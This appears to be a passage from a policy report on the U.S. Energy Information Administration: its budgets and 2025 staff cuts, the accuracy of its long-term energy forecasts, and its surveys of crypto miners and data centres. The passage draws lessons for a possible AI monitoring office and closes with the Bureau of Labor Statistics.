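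Congress sets the EIA's budget every year, and the amount has varied widely. In 2020 dollars, it rose from about $161 million in 1978 to about $247 million in 1980, after the Iranian revolution caused another oil shock. By 1984 it had fallen by half, to about $121 million. The legislators who set the budget can also object to the agency's findings. In 2008 Byron Dorgan, chairman of the Senate subcommittee that funds the EIA, used a hearing on its budget to criticise the agency for blaming a doubling of oil prices on supply and demand instead of speculation. The subcommittee's senior Republican agreed with the EIA.

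The EIA may lack the money to carry out a survey even when the law requires it. It must survey energy use in commercial buildings at least once every four years, but the most recent survey covered 2018. By 2024, tight budgets had delayed the next one. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, the EIA planned to start work on that survey but warned that finishing it would depend on funding in later years.

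### The cuts of 2025

The law lets the Administrator appoint the professional staff the agency needs, but it sets no minimum number. On 13 February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 30 EIA employees who were still on probation. A judge ordered them reinstated, and they returned in mid-March. More employees left through a government-wide programme that offered several months' paid leave to those who resigned. On 11 April, hours before a deadline, the acting administrator read all staff a statement urging them to accept the offer. By late spring, more than 100 of about 350 people had left.

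Department-wide figures suggest that this was part of a general cut and not a punishment for the EIA's findings. The Energy Department's workforce shrank by about 25% in 2025, according to GAO's *DOE Workforce*, an audit published in November 2026. The EIA's budgeted staff fell by a slightly larger share, 30%, between fiscal 2025 and 2026 (from 353 to 246), even though the law shields the agency from interference with its figures.

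The table shows what happened to some of the agency's publications in 2025. It draws on ProPublica, the American Statistical Association, Reuters (2025) and S&P Global.

| Publication | What happened in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Annual Energy Outlook | Appeared in April without its written analysis or launch event |
| International Energy Outlook | Dropped from the year's plans in April; in August a spokesperson said it might not appear until January |
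| Weekly natural gas storage figures | One short delay in May |
| Annual uranium marketing report | Moved from June to September |
| Monthly solar panel shipments | Moved from March to May, then July, then off the schedule |
| Annual solar panel shipments | Discontinued |
| Annual report on fuel storage tank capacity | Cancelled for the year |

The EIA seems to have protected its most widely used figures. The gas storage report, the only energy statistic on the government's list of principal economic indicators, was delayed only briefly. Most of the damage was to annual and specialised reports, including some on biofuels identified in Argus Media's *EIA delays some reports after staffing cuts* (2025).

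The evidence that staff losses caused these changes is stronger for some reports than for others. In an internal email, Angelina LaRose, who headed the EIA's energy analysis, blamed the loss of key staff for the decision on the international outlook. She also told the remaining analysts to write down how the models worked before more of their colleagues left. For the uranium and solar reports, the evidence comes from an unnamed source in Bloomberg Law's *Key US Energy Data Delayed or Suspended as DOGE Staff Cuts Bite* (2025). The EIA didn't answer Reuters's question about the cause. Officially, the agency said it ended the annual solar survey because the data were no longer worth the effort of collecting and publishing.

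The Annual Energy Outlook projected that, under the laws in force in December 2024, electricity from coal would fall close to zero by 2050. The administration wanted more fossil fuel production, and the Energy Department attacked the report on the day it came out. But the EIA did publish the projections, as subsection (d) entitles it to do.

The EIA released the results without the written analysis explaining them. LaRose had told staff in March that the analysis, 53 pages in draft, would not appear. Emily Schaal, a statistician who worked on the report, told ProPublica that people inside the agency feared any narrative would look ideological. An EIA spokesperson denied this and said that managers had wanted to release the results quickly. If Schaal is right, the law offered no protection, because staff who expect retaliation can censor themselves without anyone outside the agency demanding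 a change.

In its 2025 report, the American Statistical Association lowered its rating of the EIA's resources to "weak". It had too little information to update its ratings of the agency's integrity safeguards and the department's support, because statistical agencies had become reluctant to speak to outsiders or were no longer allowed to.

The budget has barely changed since. Congress provided $135 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, and the administration asked for $135.4 million for fiscal 2027, according to EIA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The request would keep staffing at the 2026 level. Between fiscal 2025 and the 2027 request, spending on employee salaries and benefits falls from $71.8 million to $56.0 million, while spending on outside support services rises from $52.4 million to $68.5 million, just over half the total. Contractors can run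 surveys and computer systems, but they may be less able to replace analysts who know why a model was built in a particular way.

The EIA has also changed how it describes itself. The 2026 request stated that, by law, the agency's data and forecasts need no other official's approval. The mission statement in the 2027 request omits this and says that the data inform economic activity and policymaking, although the law has not changed. In December 2025, Abbey said that the EIA had protected its independence at the expense of being relevant (Bikales, 2025, *EIA to launch minerals, data center surveys in modernization push*). He called independence "absolutely important" and proposed new surveys and a possible field office in Houston. His concern is reasonable, because an agency that nobody uses will struggle to defend its budget, but policymakers are also the people most likely to press a relevant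 agency for convenient answers.

### Oil in 1973 and AI now

Of the conditions that led to the EIA's founding, distrust of company figures has the clearest counterpart in AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 study of 13 large operators of AI data centres, which found that only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately from that of their other operations. Amazon could combine its data centres with its warehouses and grocery stores in one total. The group wants operators to report electricity use for training models and for running them separately, which would make the figures more informative about AI itself.

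AI has had no crisis as visible as a queue for petrol. The nearest case in the group's paper happened in Virginia, where a voltage disturbance caused 60 data centres to switch to their own generators at once, and grid operators had to reduce power generation urgently to avoid wider outages. In May 2026 the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid issued its highest level of alert about data centres. These events matter a great deal to grid engineers, but most households wouldn't have noticed them. A worse event might well lead to a law, but it would probably be about electricity use, and Congress would have less reason to ask what the models in those data centres could do.

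The oil companies' cooperation may also be hard to reproduce. Exxon and Gulf could support official statistics partly because a national total of oil stocks revealed little about any one company and might clear the industry of suspicion. The companies and the government also both measured oil in barrels. Frontier developers are so few that a total would reveal more about each of them, and they have no agreed unit for measuring what they produce. A developer accused of exaggerating its progress or hiding a risk might still welcome an official figure that supported its account.

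The largest difference between the EIA and an AI monitoring office is the demand for their data. Oil and gas prices respond to the EIA's weekly reports, and producers, utilities and traders use them in daily business. Its website receives about two million visits a month. Grid planners have a comparable need for figures on data centres' electricity use, and investors would read almost any official statistic about AI companies. But probably few businesses would change their plans every week because of a national total for training compute. The EIA lost about a third of its staff despite having users in every part of the energy industry, and an AI monitoring office used mainly by researchers and officials would have fewer people to defend it.

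## Official energy forecasts and their accuracy

Besides collecting data, the EIA must by law report every year on where American energy supply and use are heading. Lawson and colleagues describe its two main publications on this subject: the Short-Term Energy Outlook, a monthly forecast of the next one to two years, and the Annual Energy Outlook, which looks 25 to 30 years ahead. The annual outlook influences policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Energy Outlook (AEO)* (2020), the Environmental Protection Agency used it to project how many facilities an oil and gas rule would affect, and some bills would have made a particular edition the official baseline for later analysis.

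An AI monitoring office would face similar requests. The America First Policy Institute wants one mainly because it believes the government could have foreseen the electricity shortage. The EIA publishes its past forecast errors, which give some idea of how far to trust official forecasts.

### How the EIA makes the Annual Energy Outlook

The EIA's surveys provide the starting figures, such as how much fuel the country produces and how much electricity it uses. The agency enters these into the National Energy Modeling System, a model it has used since 1994. Separate modules represent the supply of each fuel, the conversion of fuels into electricity and other products, and the use of energy in homes, businesses, factories and transport. The economic growth figures come from a model the EIA bought from S&P Global. The EIA passes results between the two models until the results stop changing.

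Because the modules are linked, a change in one part of the energy system affects the others. In the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), removing recent vehicle emission rules leads to fewer electric cars and therefore more petrol use. It also cuts electricity sales by 9% and raises liquefied natural gas exports by 21%. The model is open source, so outsiders can change an assumption and run it themselves.

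Each edition has a central projection, long known as the reference case. For this projection, the EIA assumes that laws and regulations stay as they were on a cut-off date, that temporary tax credits expire on schedule, and that technology and markets broadly follow past trends. It then runs side cases with different assumptions, ten of them in the 2026 edition. In one, oil and gas wells yield 50% more than in the central case, and in another, the cost of building zero-carbon power plants falls to 40% below the central case by 2050.

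### Projections and predictions

A projection describes what would happen if certain assumptions held, whereas a prediction is a best guess about what will happen. Suppose Congress has renewed a wind subsidy several times and it is due to expire again next year. Someone predicting the growth of wind power would probably assume another renewal, but the EIA assumes the subsidy ends.

This makes the reference case useful to legislators, who can compare a bill with leaving the law unchanged. It also saves the EIA from guessing how Congress will vote. But when Congress renews the subsidy, the projection will probably be too low even if the model is sound.

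Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) note in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* that analysts and officials often use projections as forecasts, with little discussion of their uncertainty. The Congressional Research Service points out that few comparable projections exist, partly because they cost so much to produce. A company that needs some view of the future to plan a power station can use the reference case for free.

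### How accurate the projections have been

The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares reference cases since 1994 with what happened. For each year, the agency averages the percentage errors of all earlier projections, ignoring whether each was too high or too low. If the actual figure was 10 and three editions had projected 11, 12 and 13, the average error is 20%.

The table shows these errors for some of the main quantities, with their direction in the last column. An unbiased forecaster would be too high about half the time. The figures for electricity generation by source cover only editions since 2007.

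| Quantity | Average error | Projections that were too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 32% |
| Gas-fired generation | 19.8% | 8% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% |
| Crude oil price (after inflation) | 45.6% | 33% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% |
| Natural gas price for power stations (after inflation) | 46.9% | 58% |
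| Coal-fired generation | 48.8% | 98% |
| Net petroleum imports | 487.5% | 74% |

The EIA is best at forecasting quantities that change slowly. Total consumption rarely jumps, because people keep cars, boilers and factory equipment for many years. Prices are much harder to forecast. The percentage error for petroleum imports is enormous partly because percentage errors grow without limit as the true figure approaches zero. But the EIA also got the direction of trade wrong. Editions from 1998 to 2018 projected that the United States would still be a net importer of petroleum in 2020, but it became a net exporter in late 2019.

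Errors usually grow the further ahead the agency forecasts. The agency measures this with the standard deviation, or how widely the errors are spread. For electricity sales, it is 1.6% one year after an edition's first projected year, 4.6% after five years and 12.3% after fifteen. For coal consumption, it is 5%, 21% and 62% over the same intervals.

The standard deviation of forecast errors can make very poor forecasts look accurate. For solar generation fourteen years out, it is only 0.2%, but the only two editions old enough to count were both about 97% too low. The standard deviation was tiny because their errors were almost the same. An office that scores its forecasts therefore needs to publish the average error and its direction as well as the spread.

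### An example: solar power in 2021

In the 2015 edition of its forecast, the EIA projected that solar panels would generate 52.4 billion kilowatt-hours in 2021. They generated 163.7 billion, so the projection was 68% too low. The same edition overestimated total electricity sales in 2021 by only 4%.

In December 2015 Congress extended a 30% tax credit for solar power that was due to expire at the end of 2016. The EIA included the extension in its 2016 edition, along with other new laws and regulations, and lowered its estimates of what solar plants cost to build. Its projection for 2021 rose to 115.1 billion kilowatt-hours, which was still 30% too low.

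These changes removed a little over half of the original error. They don't show how much of that error came from the tax credit, because the EIA revised its cost estimates at the same time. But a substantial error remained after the extension was known. The wind forecast went from 39% too low to 14% too high in the new edition.

### The dispute over wind and solar

Energy researchers had complained about such errors for years. In *Looking the wrong way*, Gilbert and Sovacool (2016) examined twelve years of EIA projections for six kinds of renewable energy and found that most were consistently too low in the medium and long term. They considered five possible causes: the handling of state renewable energy mandates, expiring tax credits, the structure of the model, an assumption about burning biomass in coal plants, and estimates of construction costs. They thought modelling the state mandates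 properly was perhaps the most important improvement the EIA could make.

The EIA (2016) replied in March 2016 that its record offered little support for the charge of consistent underestimation. Its best evidence concerned wind. In December 2008 it had projected that the country would have 44 gigawatts of wind capacity by 2014, and critics often pointed out that the actual figure was 66. The projection predated the stimulus law of February 2009, in which Congress extended the wind tax credits. When the EIA reran the projection that April with the new law included, it got 66 gigawatts for 2014.

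This is strong evidence that policy caused that error. The 2010 edition fits the same explanation. It projected that wind generation would rise quickly until 2013 and then barely grow for eight years, as one would expect if a subsidy ended and nothing replaced it. Its projection was 26% too high for 2012 and 48% too low for 2021.

Policy changes don't excuse all of the EIA's errors, though. A projection based on current law should include existing state mandates, so if the EIA modelled them badly, that was an ordinary mistake. The agency also admitted that, like many others, it had not anticipated the sharp fall in the cost of solar panels. According to *EIA, Me, and the Art of Being Wrong*, a response from the industry group Advanced Energy United, Alex Gilbert accused the agency of "cherrypicking" data to defend itself.

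The EIA's later work suggests that the critics were at least partly right. The agency significantly changed how it models renewables after 2015, and its solar projections improved. Three years after the first projected year, the 2014 and 2015 editions were 35% and 37% too low, while the 2018 edition was 9% too high and the 2019 edition 4% too low. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) now lists falling costs alongside tax credits and state mandates as reasons why wind and solar outgrew its projections.

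The EIA also underestimated how quickly better drilling would increase oil and gas production from shale, so a simple prejudice against renewables would not explain its errors. In some years gas production exceeded even the EIA's side case with unusually plentiful supplies and rapid technical progress. Shale and solar had little in common politically, but in both industries technology improved faster than past trends suggested.

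### Uncertainty ranges from past errors

The shale example also shows a weakness of side cases. Readers naturally take the highest and lowest cases as the limits of what is likely, although the EIA attaches no probabilities to them. Kaack and colleagues checked 18 quantities in the editions from 2003 to 2014 and found that, on average, only 14% of the actual figures fell between the highest and lowest cases.

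They compared the side cases with ranges calculated from the EIA's own past errors. In the method that worked best overall, an analyst collects the errors in earlier editions' projections for a given number of years ahead, calculates their standard deviation, and centers a bell curve with that standard deviation on the new projection. For the EIA's ten-year projections of electricity sales, the standard deviation is 8.6%, so a projection of 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours would have a range of roughly 3,700 to 4,400 billion. About two in three outcomes should fall inside that range if future errors resemble past ones.

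This method described the uncertainty significantly better than the side cases did. Correcting the projections for past bias usually made them worse, because the direction of the errors changed over time. Assuming that nothing would change beat the reference case for 10 of the 18 quantities. That was partly luck, since several long-running trends flattened out during the decade tested. The comparison also treats the reference case as a best guess, which the EIA says it isn't. Still, anyone proposing an elaborate official model of AI should have to show that it beats a simple rule like this.

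The EIA adopted one of the paper's recommendations, and its 2022 retrospective includes standard deviations calculated by a similar method. The latest retrospective, published in March 2026, replaces the error tables with charts and a data file covering most cases since 2005. This gives researchers more data, but readers who want the average error for solar power now have to calculate it.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

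The EIA skipped the 2024 edition of its Annual Energy Outlook while it rebuilt its model to handle hydrogen and carbon capture. The 2025 edition modeled the law as it stood in December 2024, the last full month of the Biden administration. A spokesperson said in the Department of Energy's *DOE Statement on EIA Annual Energy Outlook* (2025) that the results reflected "the disastrous path for American energy production under the Biden administration".

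This was partly fair as a description of the assumptions, but the EIA had counted Biden's rules because they were in force, not because it endorsed them or expected them to last. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market think tank, made a more useful criticism. It blamed Biden's power plant rule for the projected closure of almost every coal plant, and argued that the EIA should have run many more scenarios. The EIA's convention of basing projections on current law had led critics to complain in 2016 that it let subsidies for renewables expire, and in 2025 that it left limits on coal in place.

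The 2026 edition restored the written analysis that was missing in 2025 and included cases without the disputed rules. The projected share of battery-electric cars among all cars and other light vehicles on the road in 2050 is about 40–46% with the vehicle emission rules and about 18% without them. The EIA also renamed the reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline" and warned readers not to treat it as the most likely case.

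The new name is clearer, and may stop some people from mistaking the central case for a prediction. But the EIA doesn't say which case is most likely, so a planner still has to choose one without the agency's help. A forecaster is also harder to hold to account if it can blame every error on a wrong assumption.

The EIA now includes AI in its model. It assumes that the number of installed AI servers will grow exponentially until at least 2040, according to the American Public Power Association, and a side case continues that growth to 2050 with heavier electricity use. Yet average economic growth across the cases ranges from 1.2% to 2.2% a year, so no case has AI pushing growth above the 2.2% a year seen from 2000 to 2025. This is partly because the S&P model supplies only three growth paths. The EIA says it is working on cases with much higher and lower growth.

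### Forecasting a faster technology

The EIA's *Case Descriptions* states that the baseline assumes "evolutionary technological growth". In AI, this assumption could distort forecasts more than assuming that the law stays fixed. Anyone who had projected the cost of using AI models from a slow historical trend would have repeated the EIA's mistake with solar panels, probably within months.

A fixed-policy baseline would still be useful to legislators. If Congress were considering new limits on chip exports, an AI monitoring office could project computing power with and without them. The baseline would mislead a grid operator deciding how many power lines to build, because the operator has to plan for the laws Congress will actually pass. The office could serve both by also publishing a best estimate with a range of uncertainty. That estimate would require judgement about future policy, which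 politicians might see as taking sides. To reduce this risk, the office could take the odds of policy changes from outside forecasters and publish them as an input to the estimate.

Publishing the model would let people find out why a forecast failed. The EIA's April 2009 rerun separated the effect of a new law from other errors. An AI office could do this routinely by rerunning its old models with the laws that were actually passed and reporting the remaining error, which would point to mistakes about technology, prices or demand.

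The office would also need a record of past errors before it could calculate ranges from them. Kaack and colleagues consider even the EIA's 30-odd annual editions a very small sample. An office that forecast total computing power every quarter would need seven and a half years to make 30 forecasts, and the early ones might be about a very different industry. In the meantime, it could use another of the paper's methods, which bases the range on how much the quantity has varied in the past. This method was best or second best for 11 of the 18 energy quantities, but it needs a reliable series of past figures, and there is no such public series for much of what happens inside AI companies.

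## The Energy Information Administration's surveys of cryptocurrency miners and data centers

The EIA has started trying to collect figures on how much electricity computers use, which bear directly on AI. At present the national figure for data centres is a modelled estimate by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives it as about 176 billion kilowatt-hours for 2023, or 4.4% of American electricity, excluding cryptocurrency. The laboratory's latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), starts from shipments of servers and other equipment, calculates how much electricity each device uses in a year, and simulates the cooling systems. It estimates that data centres could use 11.8% of the country's electricity in 2030, with scenarios ranging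 from 9.5% to 15.3%.

A survey would show whether the model is right about the present, which outsiders can't easily check now, though it can't predict how many data centres companies will build by 2030. The EIA has twice set out to get the figures directly from computing companies. Its 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners lasted about a month, and its national survey of data centres has yet to begin.

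### The emergency survey of 2024

Bitcoin miners run warehouses full of specialised computers that compete to guess a number, and the winner earns new coins. More machines make more guesses, so when the price of bitcoin rises, miners have a reason to run more machines and use more electricity. In early 2024 the EIA estimated that cryptocurrency mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of American electricity, an almost fourfold range.

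The EIA's Administrator asked the Office of Management and Budget for emergency approval, which let the agency skip the usual months of public notice and comment. According to Dietrich (2024), in *US mandates crypto energy reporting*, the Administrator argued that the miners' growing demand could reasonably be expected to harm the public. Demand was rising without a matching increase in supply, which would probably raise prices and strain the grid, and no data showed how fast this was happening. Jay Dietrich, research director of sustainability at the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, wrote partly to warn those operators that they might be surveyed next.

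OMB agreed, and on 26 January the EIA launched a compulsory survey of 82 mining companies, which it expected to cover about 150 facilities. For each month from February to July, the companies had to report each site's electricity use, average and maximum demand, and electricity supplier. They also had to report the number of mining machines and their computing power, using the industry's standard measure, the hash rate, which is the number of guesses the machines make per second.

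The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in federal court in Texas. They argued that the survey would force businesses to give up confidential information, and they disputed that mining endangered the grid. On 23 February the judge found that the EIA's evidence probably fell far short of justifying an emergency and issued a temporary restraining order. The agency suspended the survey and then settled. It agreed to destroy all the data it had collected and to start again with an ordinary request for a three-year survey, on which the industry could comment.

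The settlement left the main legal question open. As Dietrich points out, the miners challenged this particular survey but did not deny that the EIA can legally demand energy data from large users. He thought the agency would very probably use the same powers on data centres before the end of 2024. The agency did not propose a national survey until November 2026.

The EIA claimed an emergency partly because it had no data on the miners' growth, but without those data it struggled to prove that the growth was an emergency. An AI monitoring office that wanted to question AI companies quickly after an alarming event would face the same problem, and would need evidence of likely harm from another source, such as a grid operator or a testing laboratory.

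### Voluntary pilots and a promised mandatory survey

Tristan Abbey, the current Administrator, announced the data center project on 4 December 2025, about ten weeks after taking office. Axios' *New energy analysis boss plans data center info harvest* quotes him as promising "a number of surveys on data centers", without further details.

The pilots began on 25 March 2026. The EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in three regions and asked each for the energy use of at least one site. Companies in Texas and Washington state got a web questionnaire, while EIA staff interviewed those in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, in person. Abbey said the agency's existing surveys of energy consumption were decades old and that he wanted "faster cycles and finer detail".

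On the same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked him to make reporting compulsory and annual. They argued in a letter (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026) that utilities decide what to build partly from data centres' own projections of their demand. Utilities often pass the cost of new lines and power stations on to households. More immediately, the senators wanted figures that would show whether seven technology companies kept to a White House pledge, signed earlier that month, to provide or pay for the new power supplies they needed.

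Abbey replied on 9 April that the EIA was running the pilots under a general approval from OMB that allows only voluntary questions (EIA, 2026). The results would not count as official statistics, though the agency could use them in research papers. The pilots were mainly meant to show which questions companies could answer well. To save the companies time, the EIA gave each site only some of the questions, depending on the site's location. It planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states, to finish by 30 September, and would then develop a mandatory survey through the normal approval process.

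Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) presented this reply as a victory in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*. That was premature, because Abbey had written only that the EIA "currently" planned such a survey, and no company had to report anything yet.

The senators also hoped to hold individual companies to a pledge, which requires figures for each company that an ordinary statistical survey can't provide. The EIA now proposes to collect the data under CIPSEA, so it could publish only totals and couldn't give a company's answers to anyone checking the pledge. The totals could change for many reasons, and they wouldn't show which of the seven companies had paid for its own power.

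### Form EIA-872

The EIA published its proposal for the national survey on 27 November 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), Form EIA-872 would go to every data centre whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least one megawatt. Because the threshold is based on capacity, the survey would still include half-empty buildings that meet it. A facility drawing one megawatt all year would use 8.76 million kilowatt-hours.

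The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), adds that the definition covers dedicated buildings and marked-off parts of other buildings, along with their cooling and backup power, as well as campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. One megawatt is a low threshold by current standards. Federal energy regulators have approved a plan for utilities to keep a register of large customers, starting at 50 megawatts.

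The EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, taking 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours each. The agency values the time at $94.94 an hour, which comes to $1,158,268 for the whole industry, or about $827 per response.

The form would take a data centre more than four times as long as the EIA's new annual survey takes a factory. PolicyRisk's *EIA Rolls Out Annual Factory Energy Use Survey* (2026) puts the factory survey at 8,484 hours for 4,500 respondents, or about 1.9 hours each. The difference suggests that the EIA wants much more information from data centres than the year's electricity bill. Both times are the agency's own averages, and a large campus might take longer. Even so, $827 is very little for a business that runs a data centre, so the cost of filling in the form is a weak argument against it.

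It is not yet publicly known whether companies will have to answer. Voltgrid News found no statement either way in the notice. A mandatory survey seems likely, because the EIA has the legal power to compel major energy consumers to respond and Abbey told the senators that he planned one. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires the agency to state on the final form whether recipients must answer, so the question should be settled before the survey begins.

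Whether the survey is voluntary or mandatory will affect the quality of the figures more than the number of missing forms might suggest. Some companies run many of the largest sites. If one of them declined a voluntary survey for all its sites, the EIA would have to go back to modelling a large share of the national total, including the facilities that people most want to know about. The total would hardly change if a few small operators didn't respond.

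### From announcement to first data

Abbey announced the surveys on 4 December 2025, and the EIA published its proposal 358 days later. Companies and the public have until 26 January 2027 to comment.

The factory survey gives a rough idea of how long the rest of the approval process will take. The EIA published the first notice for that survey, *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes*, on 9 February 2026 and the second (EIA, 2026) 85 days later, on 5 May. At the same pace, the second notice for data centres would appear around 20 February 2027. OMB must allow 30 days for further comments, so it could approve the form in late March at the earliest, or in late April if it used its full 60 days.

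The first companies would therefore receive the form about 15½ to 16½ months after the announcement. They would need time to answer, and the EIA would need time to check their answers. The agency says it will conduct the survey in 2027 and ask companies about their data centres in 2026. If the last answers arrived in December 2027, the whole process would have taken two years. The EIA has given no date for publishing the results.

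On the schedule above, the formal procedure under the Paperwork Reduction Act takes only four to five months for the national survey, between a quarter and a third of the time from announcement to approval. The EIA spent most of the rest planning the surveys, running the pilots and writing the form. After the 2024 lawsuit, it had good reason to prepare carefully. Congress could exempt an AI monitoring office from the act, but the office would still have to find out which questions companies can answer. The main drawback of the EIA's method is that the pilots produced little the public could use in the meantime. By late November, Voltgrid News had seen no published results from them.

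An office could shorten the wait by publishing some results from its pilots, with a clear warning about their limits. The EIA's letter to the senators allows for this. The first pilots were voluntary, covered three regions and asked each site only some of the questions, so the replies can't produce a national total. But they could show, for example, how much the electricity needed for cooling varies between Texas and Virginia.

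### What the survey would leave out

The EIA says in its notice that it wants data on energy consumption and on "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", but it doesn't list the individual questions. The table compares these topics with those of the pilots and with what the two senators and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation have asked for.

| Information | Who asked for it | 2026 pilots | Notice for Form EIA-872 |
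| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual electricity use | Senators and advocacy group | Included | Included |
| Electricity generated on site | Senators | Included | Not specified |
| Cooling | Advocacy group | Included | Not specified |
| Hourly and peak demand | Senators | Not listed | Demand mentioned, no details |
| AI servers compared with other computing | Senators | Type of data centre only | Not specified |
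| Training models compared with running them | Advocacy group | Not listed | Not specified |
| Prices paid for electricity | Senators | Not listed | Not specified |

The notice also doesn't mention the number or type of chips. The pilots included "server metrics", which might cover some of this, but the EIA hasn't said that the final form will include them. Electricity use is a poor substitute for a chip count, because a newer chip can do far more calculation with the same power. If a data centre replaced all its old chips and its electricity use stayed the same, its compute could rise several times over without changing the EIA's total.

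The pilots' main measure of efficiency, power usage effectiveness, doesn't solve this. It is the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. If a site draws 12 megawatts and its computers use 10, the ratio is 1.2, and the other 2 megawatts go mostly to cooling and power equipment. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the ratio doesn't measure how well the computers use their share. A company could improve its ratio by leaving idle servers switched on, because the wasted electricity would count as computing. The group prefers measures of the equipment itself, but few companies have adopted these measures, which don't yet account for AI chips.

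The main argument for separating training from running models is that it would help grid operators. During training, a data centre's demand can jump or fall in less than a second, as the machines switch between calculating and saving their progress. Demand from people using a finished model is steadier and follows the time of day. A grid operator who knew the mix could keep the right amount of power in reserve. Operators in Texas and on the eastern grid have seen demand drop by about 1,500 megawatts when data centres switched to backup generators.

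An annual survey wouldn't help much with sudden changes like these, even if it included the split, because a site's yearly total can be the same whether its demand was steady or fluctuated all day. To track these changes, operators need measurements at the connection to the grid. Americans for Responsible Innovation separately proposes bringing large data centres under federal reliability standards, and 商傳媒 reports that the body overseeing grid reliability has since submitted a standard for computing sites of 50 megawatts or more. The annual split would be more useful to people studying AI, since it would show whether the industry was using more of its power to build new models or to serve customers.

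Information about what data centres' computers are used for could be difficult to collect. Data centre operators often rent space or machines to others and may not know what their customers do with them. An AI developer would know, but the EIA can compel answers only from energy suppliers and major energy consumers. A developer that rented all its compute might argue that the data centre operator was the energy consumer. Congress could remove the doubt by naming AI developers in the law.

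### The industry's objections

Most of the industry's resistance is about confidentiality. Companies still treat most data on data centres' energy use as proprietary, according to Energy Central's summary of a Wired article. The miners made the same argument in court in 2024. The argument has some merit, because a competitor who knew a site's electricity use and chip type could estimate its compute fairly well. Trade groups can file formal objections to Form EIA-872 until the comment period closes.

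The EIA publishes only totals, under CIPSEA's confidentiality pledge. This seems adequate for total electricity use, because a national figure built from 1,400 responses would reveal little about any one respondent. Regional figures might need more care where one company dominates.

More detailed figures would be harder to keep confidential. A national total for electricity used to train AI models might come mostly from three or four frontier developers, and each could subtract its own figure to learn roughly what the others used. The EIA might then have to suppress the total, and the companies would have done the extra reporting without the public seeing the result. The senators recommended that the EIA publish the information it collects. If they want data published for each site, Congress would have to require disclosure in a separate law and accept that companies would treat their answers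 as public statements.

### Asking the utilities instead

A new law gives the government a way to get some of these figures without asking the data centres. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, and Congress completed its passage on 1 December. The president signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

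Most of the public argument about the act concerned electricity bills. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that, under the version the Senate passed, federal regulators would make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Hawley, who had asked for the mandatory survey, was one of two Republicans who voted against the bill. The bill would also require utilities to report separately how much electricity they sell to data centres. According to 商傳媒, the act requires the EIA to collect these figures by changing Form EIA-861, on which utilities must already report their sales and prices every year.

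Collecting the data from utilities avoids several of the problems with Form EIA-872. A utility already meters what it sells to each customer, so it mainly has to identify which customers are data centres. The EIA has been collecting its utility form for years, and a data centre operator can't keep its purchases out of the total by refusing to answer. The agency will still have to revise the utility form and get OMB's approval, which could take months.

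The utilities' figures would miss any electricity that a data centre generates for itself. The EIA asked about self-generation in its pilots, and it may matter more as companies build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Utilities also don't know what chips are inside a building or what those chips are doing, and they may find it hard to classify a customer whose server hall and factory share a meter.

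The two forms would be most useful together. If data centres reported buying much less electricity than utilities reported selling to them, the EIA would know that some sites were missing or that someone had misunderstood a question. Officials had no such check on the oil companies in 1973. The comparison would work best if both forms used the same definition of a data centre, which the EIA could arrange while it is still writing one form and revising the other.

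Data from the utility form could also reveal some of what the EIA has promised to keep confidential in the data centre survey. If the EIA published each utility's sales to data centres, anyone could work out the consumption of a site that was the only data centre in its utility's area. The agency would have to combine or withhold such figures to keep its promise.

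## The Bureau of Labor Statistics: public trust and the dismissal of its commissioner

Every month the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces the official American figures for jobs, unemployment and consumer prices. The Federal Reserve relies on them to set interest rates, and the government uses BLS's price index to raise pensions in line with the cost of living. Presidents want these numbers to look good, so BLS faces more political pressure than the EIA. The EIA's head has an explicit legal right to publish without anyone's approval. BLS has the general protection of the Trust Regulation, but much of its independence has depended on custom.

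### How BLS earns trust

The commissioner is the only political appointee at BLS (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Career staff, who normally stay when administrations change, collect the answers, calculate the estimates and write the reports. William Beach, whom President Trump appointed as commissioner in his first term, has said that commissioners first see the jobs figures two days before publication, after staff have finished them. A commissioner who wanted a different number would have to persuade or replace many people, any of whom could tell a journalist.

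Like every recognised statistical agency, BLS announces its release dates in advance. It publishes the jobs report at 8:30 a.m., the time given for 6 November 2026 in the embargo notice on its *Employment Situation Summary* (2026).

The agency also publishes its methods and a record of its own errors. One table lists every revision to the national jobs figure since 1979, so anyone who suspects BLS of flattering one party can check whether its first estimates ran too high under that party's presidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025) reports that the average change between the first and third estimates since 2003 is 51,000 jobs, ignoring direction. When increases and decreases offset each other, the average is a rise of 9,000, so the first estimates have been slightly too low on average.

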